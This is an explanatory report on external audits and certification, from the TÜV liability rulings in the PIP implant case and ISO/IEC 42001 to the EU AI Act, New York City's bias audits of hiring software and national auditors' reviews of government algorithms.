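In case C-219/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether its certificate could remain valid. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to determine when patients can claim damages from them.

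French courts reached very different conclusions about TÜV's liability:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV not liable |
| 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 decision quashed, case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in other claims | TÜV liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV liable from September 2006 |
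| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Breach of duty upheld, parts of both 2021 decisions quashed |

After the 2015 decision, hundreds of women faced having to repay damages they had already received (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). In February 2021 the Aix court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 who had not shown they had the certified model, according to its press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The court awarded each successful claimant €3,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021).

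In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been negligent, but not the Aix court's reasoning about which implants TÜV was responsible for. The Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and they thought TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the rest of the case to Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that a certifier could be liable for not carrying out inspections that might have revealed the defect.

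In a second 2023 ruling, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*, the Cour de cassation upheld findings that TÜV's auditors had recorded major, recurring faults in how PIP sterilized implants and handled complaints, but had played down the faults and recommended keeping the certificate. Most of the auditors came from TÜV's French sister company, which had grown close to PIP and had set the certifier's fee. In DeAngelo's terms, the auditors failed to discover the gel and also underreported the problems they did discover.

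According to *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV maintains that its role was to verify procedures, "not to test the final products", and that PIP systematically concealed the evidence. The criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud, which is consistent with the civil rulings because a certifier can be both deceived and careless.

Like the purchasing officers in Chile, certifiers now had an incentive to reduce their exposure by doing less. The law firm Jones Day (2019) traced TÜV's liability in the rulings to its statement that it had audited PIP's raw-material records. A certifier that had never opened those records would have had less evidence to act on, and so perhaps a better defense.

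### What changed for medical devices

The EU made several of the optional checks compulsory. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits, and the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and in effect since 2021, required them at least once every five years. As adopted, the regulation also requires the notified body to test a sample of devices, or of material from the production line, during these visits. For the highest-risk devices, regular surveillance must include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices, a comparison that would have exposed PIP in 2004.

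Even a small sample would help. According to TÜV, only some of PIP's implants contained the undeclared gel. If a quarter of them did, a laboratory that analyzed ten implants chosen at random would have had a 94% chance of finding the gel in at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

The regulation did not change who chooses the notified body. The manufacturer still does, and pays it.

### A certificate for the organization

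TÜV certified PIP's quality system and the implant's design. Neither certificate covered the gel in a particular implant. But patients and surgeons saw the CE mark on the product, and the Cour de cassation accepted that the mark inspires trust because it is supposed to show that the manufacturer has been through strict checks. The court applied this reasoning even to women outside the EU, where the mark has no legal force.

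The standards bodies know that buyers confuse a certified management system with a certified product. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for management-system certifiers, forbids certified companies to put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or to use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. But a customer who sees the mark on a company's website may still think the product conforms, and the company gains nothing by correcting the mistake.

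The customer's inference is sometimes reasonable. If PIP had used NuSil gel, as its documents required, patients would have received the approved implant. The inference is weaker for AI because a developer can follow its procedures faithfully and still end up with a faulty product, as in the invented example of the chatbot filter.

### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organization develops or uses AI. The organization must assess the risks of its AI systems and the systems' impact on people, decide how to handle those risks, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, one of which is to define and document how the organization verifies and validates its AI systems. The organization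 can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. The standard does not set a maximum error rate for any system.

The company chooses and pays a certifier, and they agree on the scope, which may take in the whole company or only one product or department. The audit has two stages. First the auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. Then they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company applies its system in practice. The company has to deal with any major nonconformity before getting a certificate, and someone outside the audit team makes the final decision. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

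At the invented chatbot company, the auditors would look for a risk assessment that mentions self-harm, a plan for testing the filter, and records showing that the tests took place. They should object if the company had set a limit of 5% and ignored its own finding of 13%, but if it had set the limit at 15%, its paperwork would be in order. A good auditor might ask how the company chose 15%, but the standard contains no number to compare it with.

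ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers. It adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, mainly on what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. The general rules already bar a certifier from helping to design a management system that it then certifies. These requirements address competence and some conflicts of interest but do not require auditors to run the AI system. In many countries a national accreditation body oversees the certifiers, partly by watching them at work, whereas in the Gujarat back-checks engineers repeated the auditors' measurements.

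### Two routes through the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including some in hiring, credit scoring and education. A developer has to show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before putting the CE mark on it, and can do this in two main ways.

Under internal control, the developer checks its own quality system and technical documentation and signs a declaration that they comply, with no outsider involved. Most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, follow this route. The Act requires developers to test these systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but developers can choose any thresholds that suit the system's purpose.

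Under the other route, a notified body reviews both the quality system and the technical documentation. The Act reserves this route mainly for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Even their developers can choose internal control if they have fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products that have their own EU safety rules generally goes through the existing procedure for the product.

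Outside review under the AI Act is stricter than the procedure PIP went through. If a notified body is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the training and test data, and in some circumstances to the model. But it has to run its own tests only if it is dissatisfied, so a developer with impressive test reports may never face an independent test.

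None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will apply to the listed high-risk uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself meet the requirements of either route, although the work of earning one may help a developer prepare.

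### The allegations against Delve

PIP deceived its certifier, whereas Delve, a US startup that sells software for passing compliance audits, is accused of arranging certificates for customers without the checks behind them. An anonymous author who claims to work for one of Delve's customers made the accusation in March 2026, in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026).

Most of the allegations concern SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, usually for the company's business customers. The accountants have to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. According to deepdelver, Delve wrote the conclusions in advance and audit firms signed them without independent checks. Delve's customers could allegedly accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, ten preset risks and three invented security incidents. The author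 also alleges that before new customers had done any work, Delve gave them a public page listing their security measures, including a penetration test (a simulated attack) that never happened.

Delve's founders deny the accusations and called them a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A digest of TechCrunch's coverage by the Mexican university UDLAP adds that Delve said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free re-audits, and that its chief executive admitted it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Those steps suggest that some audits were poor, but do not establish that Delve fabricated evidence. The post accusing Delve was written by an anonymous, unhappy customer, though it links to leaked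 reports that other people can examine.

The allegations concern security and privacy compliance, not the behavior of AI models, but some of the customers named in them are AI companies. A buyer who received one of the disputed reports could hardly have told it from a sound one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal consequences. In the PIP case, by contrast, the French courts held the certifier responsible.

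### Adding tests of the product

Some certifiers now offer to test a company's AI products as well as examine the company. AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. In 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The offering includes quarterly technical tests of the agents, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*.

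Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells the kind of AI assurance she describes, so she has an interest in viewing it as promising. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. An insurer has good reason to want accurate tests, since it pays when an insured agent causes a loss. But it also wants customers, and a standard that most agents fail would be hard to sell. Without a published comparison of the test results and certified agents' later performance, readers can't tell whether the certificate predicts anything.

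Frequent retesting suits AI better than it would suit breast implants, because developers change AI systems so often. Suppose an update raises the chatbot filter's miss rate from 5% to 13%, adding 800 missed messages a month. If updates can come at any time, a quarterly test will find the problem after six weeks on average, by which point the filter has missed about 1,200 extra messages. With a yearly test, the average delay is six months, and the filter misses about 4,800 extra messages.

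The retests will be less informative if the developer knows the questions in advance, because it can tune the agent to pass them, much as PIP's employees cleared away the gel before an announced visit. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favorable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. A company might have its customer-service agent tested every quarter and display the certificate beside a medical chatbot that nobody outside the company has tested.

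## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor calculate how applicants of each sex, race and ethnicity fared, and to publish the figures. This audit measures the software's results, whereas an auditor can certify a company's AI management system without running any of its software. When enforcement began in July 2023, no other jurisdiction required bias audits of commercial software. Few employers have published an audit, and the city has rarely enforced the law.

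### Which tools count, and who can audit them

The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department's rule, which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces, applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a tag or a ranking of candidates. It covers such software only if the output substantially assists or replaces human judgment, which means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight is therefore outside the law, as long as it doesn't use the score to overrule other conclusions.

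The auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgment. Anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool is disqualified, as is anyone who works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer or the vendor chooses the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there.

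Each audit is valid for one year. The employer must post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group and the date it began using the tool. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

The law does not set a passing score. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. Employers must still follow federal, state and city laws against discrimination, but the department does not enforce those laws and refers such complaints to the city's human rights commission. The department can fine an employer for using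 a tool without an audit or without the required notices. Under the New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and can later reach $1,500 per violation per day.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

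Under the long-standing "four-fifths rule", US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no threshold.

Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median score for all applicants, and divides the rates in the same way.

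### Applicants of unknown sex

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor has to report how many there were but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far these applicants could move the result. They assumed that all of them belonged to one group, and then that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them:

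- Lowest possible selection rate = selected / (applied + unknown)
- Highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

Suppose 20 more people apply in the example without stating their sex. If all 20 are women and the tool rejects them all, the women's selection rate is 40 / 120, or 33%, and the impact ratio falls to 0.67. If the tool selects them all, the rate is 60 / 120, or 50%, and the ratio rises to 1.0. The published figure is 0.8 in both cases. Even one rejected woman who didn't state her sex would lower the true ratio to 0.79 (40 / 101, divided by 0.50), below the 0.8 line.

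These are extreme cases. If the 20 were half men and half women and fared like everyone else, the ratio would still be 0.8. But several audits lacked data on more than half of their applicants. With 300 unknown applicants and 200 known ones, the same calculation gives anything from 0.2 to 1.7, so the published ratio is almost no evidence of how the tool treated women.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits they examined lacked data on some applicants' sex or race. Depending on what the missing data would have shown, as many as 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The city doesn't let auditors infer the missing data, for example from applicants' names.

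### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues spent about 18 months searching for audits. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Two of the researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. The team released its data, so others can check the analysis.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Low ratios can occur by chance, because an audit reports many ratios and some groups are tiny, so the figure doesn't show that half the tools discriminated. If a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of race, and only ten people from one group apply, there is a 17% chance that it will select three or fewer of them, for a ratio of 0.6 or less. A low ratio is a reason to investigate,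 but the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

Three-quarters of the audit reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records. The researchers could not tell which kind of data the rest used. The department set no requirements for test data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither result could show how the tool treats people.

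Auditors may also pool records from several employers and from different kinds of jobs, which can hide bias completely. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for sales jobs. The impact ratio is 0.5 in each job, against women in engineering and against men in sales. In the pooled data, the tool selects 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. A Stanford study also found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role, according to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

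For tools that give scores, the metric can miss a disparity even with perfect data. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 1.0, but the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, who are 15 men and 5 women. The women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. Employers commonly set their own cutoffs, but the audit only has to report the comparison at the median. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page on the rule, records that Holistic AI, a firm that conducts these audits, warned the city during the rulemaking that the metric could give misleading results for some distributions of scores.

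An impact ratio also can't show whether the tool is fairer than the recruiters it replaced. Another commenter on the same page complained that people who skim résumés for ten seconds are biased too and leave no record of their reasons. Without a comparable figure for human screening, an employer that drops a tool with a ratio of 0.75 may be replacing it with a less fair process.

### Auditors who depend on the vendor for data

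Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. They invited 42 people, and some firms that had published audits declined. Some of the researchers had also submitted comments on the draft rule, so they were not neutral on the subject. The interviews are good evidence of the difficulties auditors face but not of how common each one is.

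The biggest practical difficulty was access to data. The law applies to employers, but most of them lease their software from vendors, which hold the records and have no duty under the law to hand them over. Some auditors described confidentiality agreements that blocked access, and one had to be aggressive with vendors. The same auditor pointed out that the city gave hardly any guidance on sampling, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows that gave "stellar results", and readers of the published summary would not be able to tell.

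Some clients had not collected data on sex or ethnicity and believed this made bias impossible. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the national population is. Interviewees said some auditors guessed sex or race from names, despite the city's ban on doing so.

The interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some sold advice on reducing bias to the companies they audited, while others thought an auditor should give no advice. Two pointed out that US law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Employers' own staff did a few of the early audits, on the theory that another department was independent enough, although the city's rule bars auditors who work for the employer.

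Several interviewees also saw benefits. Some of their clients had started to discuss and document how they used AI. One auditor found that clients who had shared little data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. These clients presumably saw the audit as more than a formality and wanted to know whether their tools were biased.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

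For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the largest check of employers, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The study did not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law.

If the students found no audit, the employer might not use a hiring tool at all. It might use one but have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or it might never have heard of the law. It might also have commissioned an audit and withheld a bad result, or posted the report somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where outsiders can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or is not covered by it.

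The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. If only 20 did, 18 reports would mean 90% compliance, but if 200 did, the rate would be 9%. Hiring software is common. The hospital group NYU Langone told the city in 2023 that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and needed data analytics to process them. But whether the law covers such software depends on how much weight recruiters give its output, which only the employer knows.

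Under the "substantially assist" test, two employers can buy the same tool and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies. Applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision. The test was the main subject of lobbying. Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments from the last public consultation round and found that civil rights groups often wanted the test removed because it would let employers exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry commenters wanted.

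Employers also have a financial reason to decide that they are not covered. An employer fined the maximum every day for a year would pay $547,500, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether they are covered may help explain why nearly all the ratios in the audits they found were above 0.8. If employers with bad results tend not to publish, the public audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

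Much of this uncertainty would go away if every employer that used software to score or rank applicants had to file a short statement explaining why the law did or didn't apply. Failing to file would be a violation that anyone could see, and the city could investigate false statements. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a related reform, which is to make employers submit their audits to a public register. Currently, some employers replace last year's report with the new one at the same web address.

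### An outcome measure without a consequence

Local Law 144 requires evidence about outcomes, but its audit criteria cover only paperwork. An employer whose tool selects women at 30% of the rate for men complies if it publishes the figure and sends the notices. Using a tool whose audit is 13 months old breaks the law, even if the tool is perfectly even-handed.

The law could become a formality even though auditors measure results, because it gives the department no power to act on a bad ratio. The department can punish only a missing or defective audit or notice, so a cautious employer will focus on getting those right. In Gujarat, by contrast, readings from boiler chimneys mattered because there was a legal limit and the regulator sometimes closed plants that far exceeded it.

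The law's supporters expected publicity to reduce bias without a legal limit. They thought applicants would avoid biased employers, and employers would press vendors for fairer tools. But applicants would first have to find the audit, understand a table of ratios and have other jobs to choose from. Lawyers are more likely to read the audits. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the reports could support lawsuits, but another doubted that an applicant could meet the burden of proof.

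Adding a passing score of 0.8, the obvious fix, could make the audits less honest if nothing else changed. Auditors can already choose which records to include and whether to pool them, and their clients would have a strong reason to want a score of 0.81, just as plant owners in Gujarat wanted readings just under the legal limit. Some small groups would also score below 0.8 by chance. A passing score would therefore need rules on which data to use, an allowance for sample size and someone to repeat the calculation.

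Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which borrows from New York's, requires employers to notify applicants from October 2027 but not to commission bias audits (Washington Legal Foundation, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Courts may still consider evidence that an employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated the use of AI in hiring as a civil rights violation if it has a discriminatory effect, but employers can decide whether to measure that effect.

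### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and repeated a review the department had already done. They concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

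The state auditors checked the department's work by repeating its review of 32 companies' published bias audits. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and gains if enforcement gets stricter.

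Nobody has fully investigated the 17 possible violations, and one company may account for several of them. They also exclude employers that published no audit, because the department chose the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the ACLU. Even so, the gap between one and 17 is hard to explain by differences in judgment alone. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for the review or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

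The department otherwise waited for complaints and received very few. One reason may be that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. The department also asks people who complain to name the tool and its type. Applicants who never received a notice may not know that software scored them, or which product it was, so the worst violations are among the least likely to produce a complaint.

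Sources disagree on whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the state auditors concluded that it could do so but rarely had. Six months before the auditors' report, then-commissioner Mayuga told the City Council that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described the department's approach as "education-first".

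### The city's response and enforcement in 2026

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the technology office. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

A demonstration would show what score a tool gives but not how much recruiters rely on it. To test an employer's claim that it isn't covered, the city would need records of scores and decisions. If nearly everyone above a certain score got an interview and nobody below it did, the score probably determined who was interviewed, regardless of the employer's policy.

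The department declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that state auditors had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But because the department relies on complaints, and its hotline misdirects them, it would have little such evidence even if violations were widespread.

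The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, a former consumer protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October, Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

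These are signs of intent, not penalties under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under the law, and in August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation's paper still described enforcement as quiet. That month, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection still stated on its web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023.

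The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight inside the department to receive complaints about such systems, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The office could give the department the expertise that Mayuga said it lacked, but the department would still have no minimum impact ratio to enforce.

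## Government auditors examining government AI

A government agency cannot choose or dismiss its national auditor, and it usually has to hand over the records the auditor asks for. Yet public audit offices have mostly examined how agencies manage their AI systems, so independence and access are not enough to make auditors routinely test the systems themselves.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) included a framework for auditing algorithms, which the office wrote because the government had no set of basic requirements of its own. A year later, the auditors applied it to nine algorithms. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), published under the office's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, gives the fullest account.

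The auditors looked for algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that agencies were likely to be using badly. They chose a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex technology, so the results can't be generalized to all government algorithms. The algorithms also had to be in use, which ruled out a model that the benefits department had used until July 2020 to select applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority had found that its use of nationality was discriminatory.

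The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and applies ethical principles to all four. Its questions include whether the agency monitors the algorithm's output, whether the data are biased, and whether employees lose access when they leave.

Each agency explained how it limited each risk and supplied supporting documents. At least two auditors then rated every control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, based on the documents, the interviews and what they observed during them. If a control was ineffective, they rated the remaining risk as high unless the context or other measures reduced it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important element.

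| What the algorithm does | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Pass |
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Data exchange | Pass |
| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Data exchange | Pass |
| Assesses applications for COVID-19 business aid | Risk model | Fail, mainly on IT management |
| Assesses applications for housing benefit | Decision tree | Fail, mainly on IT management |
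| Assesses applications for state pensions | Decision tree | Fail, mainly on IT management |
| Searches for earlier registrations of migrants | Search tool | Fail in several areas |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Fail in several areas |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Learning system | Fail in several areas |

The auditors inspected the models and could explain in broad terms how they worked, except for the passport-photo software. The agency had outsourced that software without clear agreements and did not know which variables it used. The auditors did not describe running cases through any algorithm to check the results. They wrote that they could not rule out bias, because most of the agencies had not checked for it.

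An algorithm could therefore pass without anyone knowing how often it was wrong. In October 2022, answering parliament's questions about the audit, the government said it had no figures on how often municipalities acted on the welfare alerts or whether the alerts were correct (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022). Errors may be rare, because the alerts come from simple comparisons of records, such as whether two municipalities are paying the same person, but nobody had counted them. The driver-testing office, by contrast, regularly checked a sample of its algorithm's decisions and had found no faults.

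After the audit, the state secretary for digitization asked information and privacy officers in the ministries whether the six algorithms that had failed could stay in use while the agencies fixed the problems. She concluded from their assessments that they could. Several agencies disputed the findings, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

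The justice minister replied that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's measures as effective, and that the police had taken most of the others but not documented them well enough. The migration service asked why the auditors considered a simple search tool high-risk, but the ministry promised an impact analysis. If the auditors had compared the police's predictions with the burglaries that followed, the two sides could have argued about both the system's paperwork and whether it worked.

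### Unequal results from neutral rules

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk score from 2012 to 2023 to help decide which students to check for improper claims. The score depended on a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how these apparently neutral factors led to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background. The problem went unnoticed for more than ten years, while the algorithm scored over 350,000 students.

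For example, suppose a rule flags 20% of vocational students and 5% of all others. If 60% of one group and 30% of another are in vocational education, the rule flags 14% of the first group and 9.5% of the second, even though it doesn't use anyone's origin.

In 2023 the nonprofit Algorithm Audit tested DUO's algorithm for this kind of disparity. DUO supplied the data it had processed, and the national statistics office supplied aggregated figures on students' countries of birth and origin. The nonprofit compared how often the algorithm classified students in each group as high-risk. In 2024 the responsible minister apologized for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

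Auditors often have no data on people's origins, partly because privacy law restricts its collection, so Holstege and colleagues, some of whom work for Algorithm Audit, tried a second method that does not need it. Their software split the students into clusters by repeatedly dividing the cluster whose members' risk classifications varied most. The researchers then used separate data to check whether the most affected cluster differed from the other students by more than chance.

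That cluster had relatively many vocational students and students who lived near their parents, the same groups that the first test had found to be disadvantaged. Finding it was fairly easy because the algorithm used those characteristics to assign its scores. Someone still has to find out who the students in a cluster are and whether the difference is justified. European law allows some unequal effects if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary.

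The DUO case also shows that auditors can miss bias when they only read a list of variables. The Dutch state auditors noted in their 2022 report that six of the nine organizations used no variables, such as nationality, that encourage discrimination. An auditor who read DUO's three variables might have been reassured in the same way. Under their framework, the state auditors would probably have marked DUO down for not checking for bias, but they would not have learned that the bias existed.

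### Governance first in Australia, Queensland and New York

In the foreword to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO)'s 2024–25 audit of AI at the Australian Taxation Office, Auditor-General Caralee McLiesh wrote that her office would focus on governance at first, while it learned to do more technical audits. She said it would need to invest in knowledge, methods and skills to "test more deeply how AI tools operate in practice".

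In May 2024, the tax office was using 43 of its own AI models. In August, 74% of its models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment, though its own framework required one. The auditors examined 14 models that the tax office had built and deployed since July 2023 and found no evidence that it was continuing to monitor their performance. They judged its arrangements "partly effective". The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations and planned to have a monitoring system for its models by December 2026.

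These findings are useful, but taxpayers can't tell from them whether the models single out the wrong people. Without the assessments, the tax office will struggle to show that its models are fair and reliable.

The Queensland Audit Office took a similar approach in 2025, when it examined how the state managed the ethical risks of a government chatbot and of roadside cameras that use AI to spot drivers using their phones. It found that the transport department had not fully assessed the cameras' ethical risks. The New York State Comptroller reported in 2023 that New York City lacked an effective framework for governing its own use of AI, and in 2025 that state agencies had too little central guidance. The Comptroller's office also checks other reviewers' work when such work exists, and it later repeated the city's review of hiring-software audits.

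### Six questions for a chatbot

Canada's auditors tested an AI system directly, using very little technology. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada asked the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions about taxes and benefits. Charlie answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six correctly.

Six questions are too few to estimate Charlie's accuracy precisely. If they were a random sample of what people ask, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. But the result is a good reason to ask a few hundred more. The auditors needed to know tax rules more than machine learning, and their criterion was Canadian taxpayers' right to complete, accurate and clear information.

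In the same audit, they made 167 test calls to the agency's human staff. The agency had reported accuracy and call quality above 87% since 2019, but its staff answered only 17% of the auditors' general questions about individual taxes correctly. The agency's figure may still have been correct, because general questions make up only about a fifth of the calls that staff answer, and answers about callers' own tax accounts were 93% accurate in a sample of recorded calls. Without the test calls, the auditors would have had much less reason to doubt the agency's figure. Their office's legal mandate on effectiveness refers to agencies' procedures for measuring it.

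An auditor can also use tests others have run. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose AI "scribes", which write medical notes from doctors' conversations with patients. The officials buying the software had already tested it on two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). They found wrong, invented or missing information in notes from most of the 20 approved vendors' systems.

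The Ontario auditors also criticized a vendor's test of identity-checking software that uses facial recognition. They could tell without running the software that the sample was too small and did not represent Ontario's population, although the government's own AI directive required representative data.

### What an audit of machine learning requires

Audit offices in Britain, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway have jointly written a white paper and a catalogue of questions to guide auditors of machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from data. Britain's National Audit Office summarizes the main risks. Developers may focus on a numerical score and neglect fairness or the law. The officials who use the model may never have told the developers what they need. Agencies may buy a model without knowing how to maintain it.

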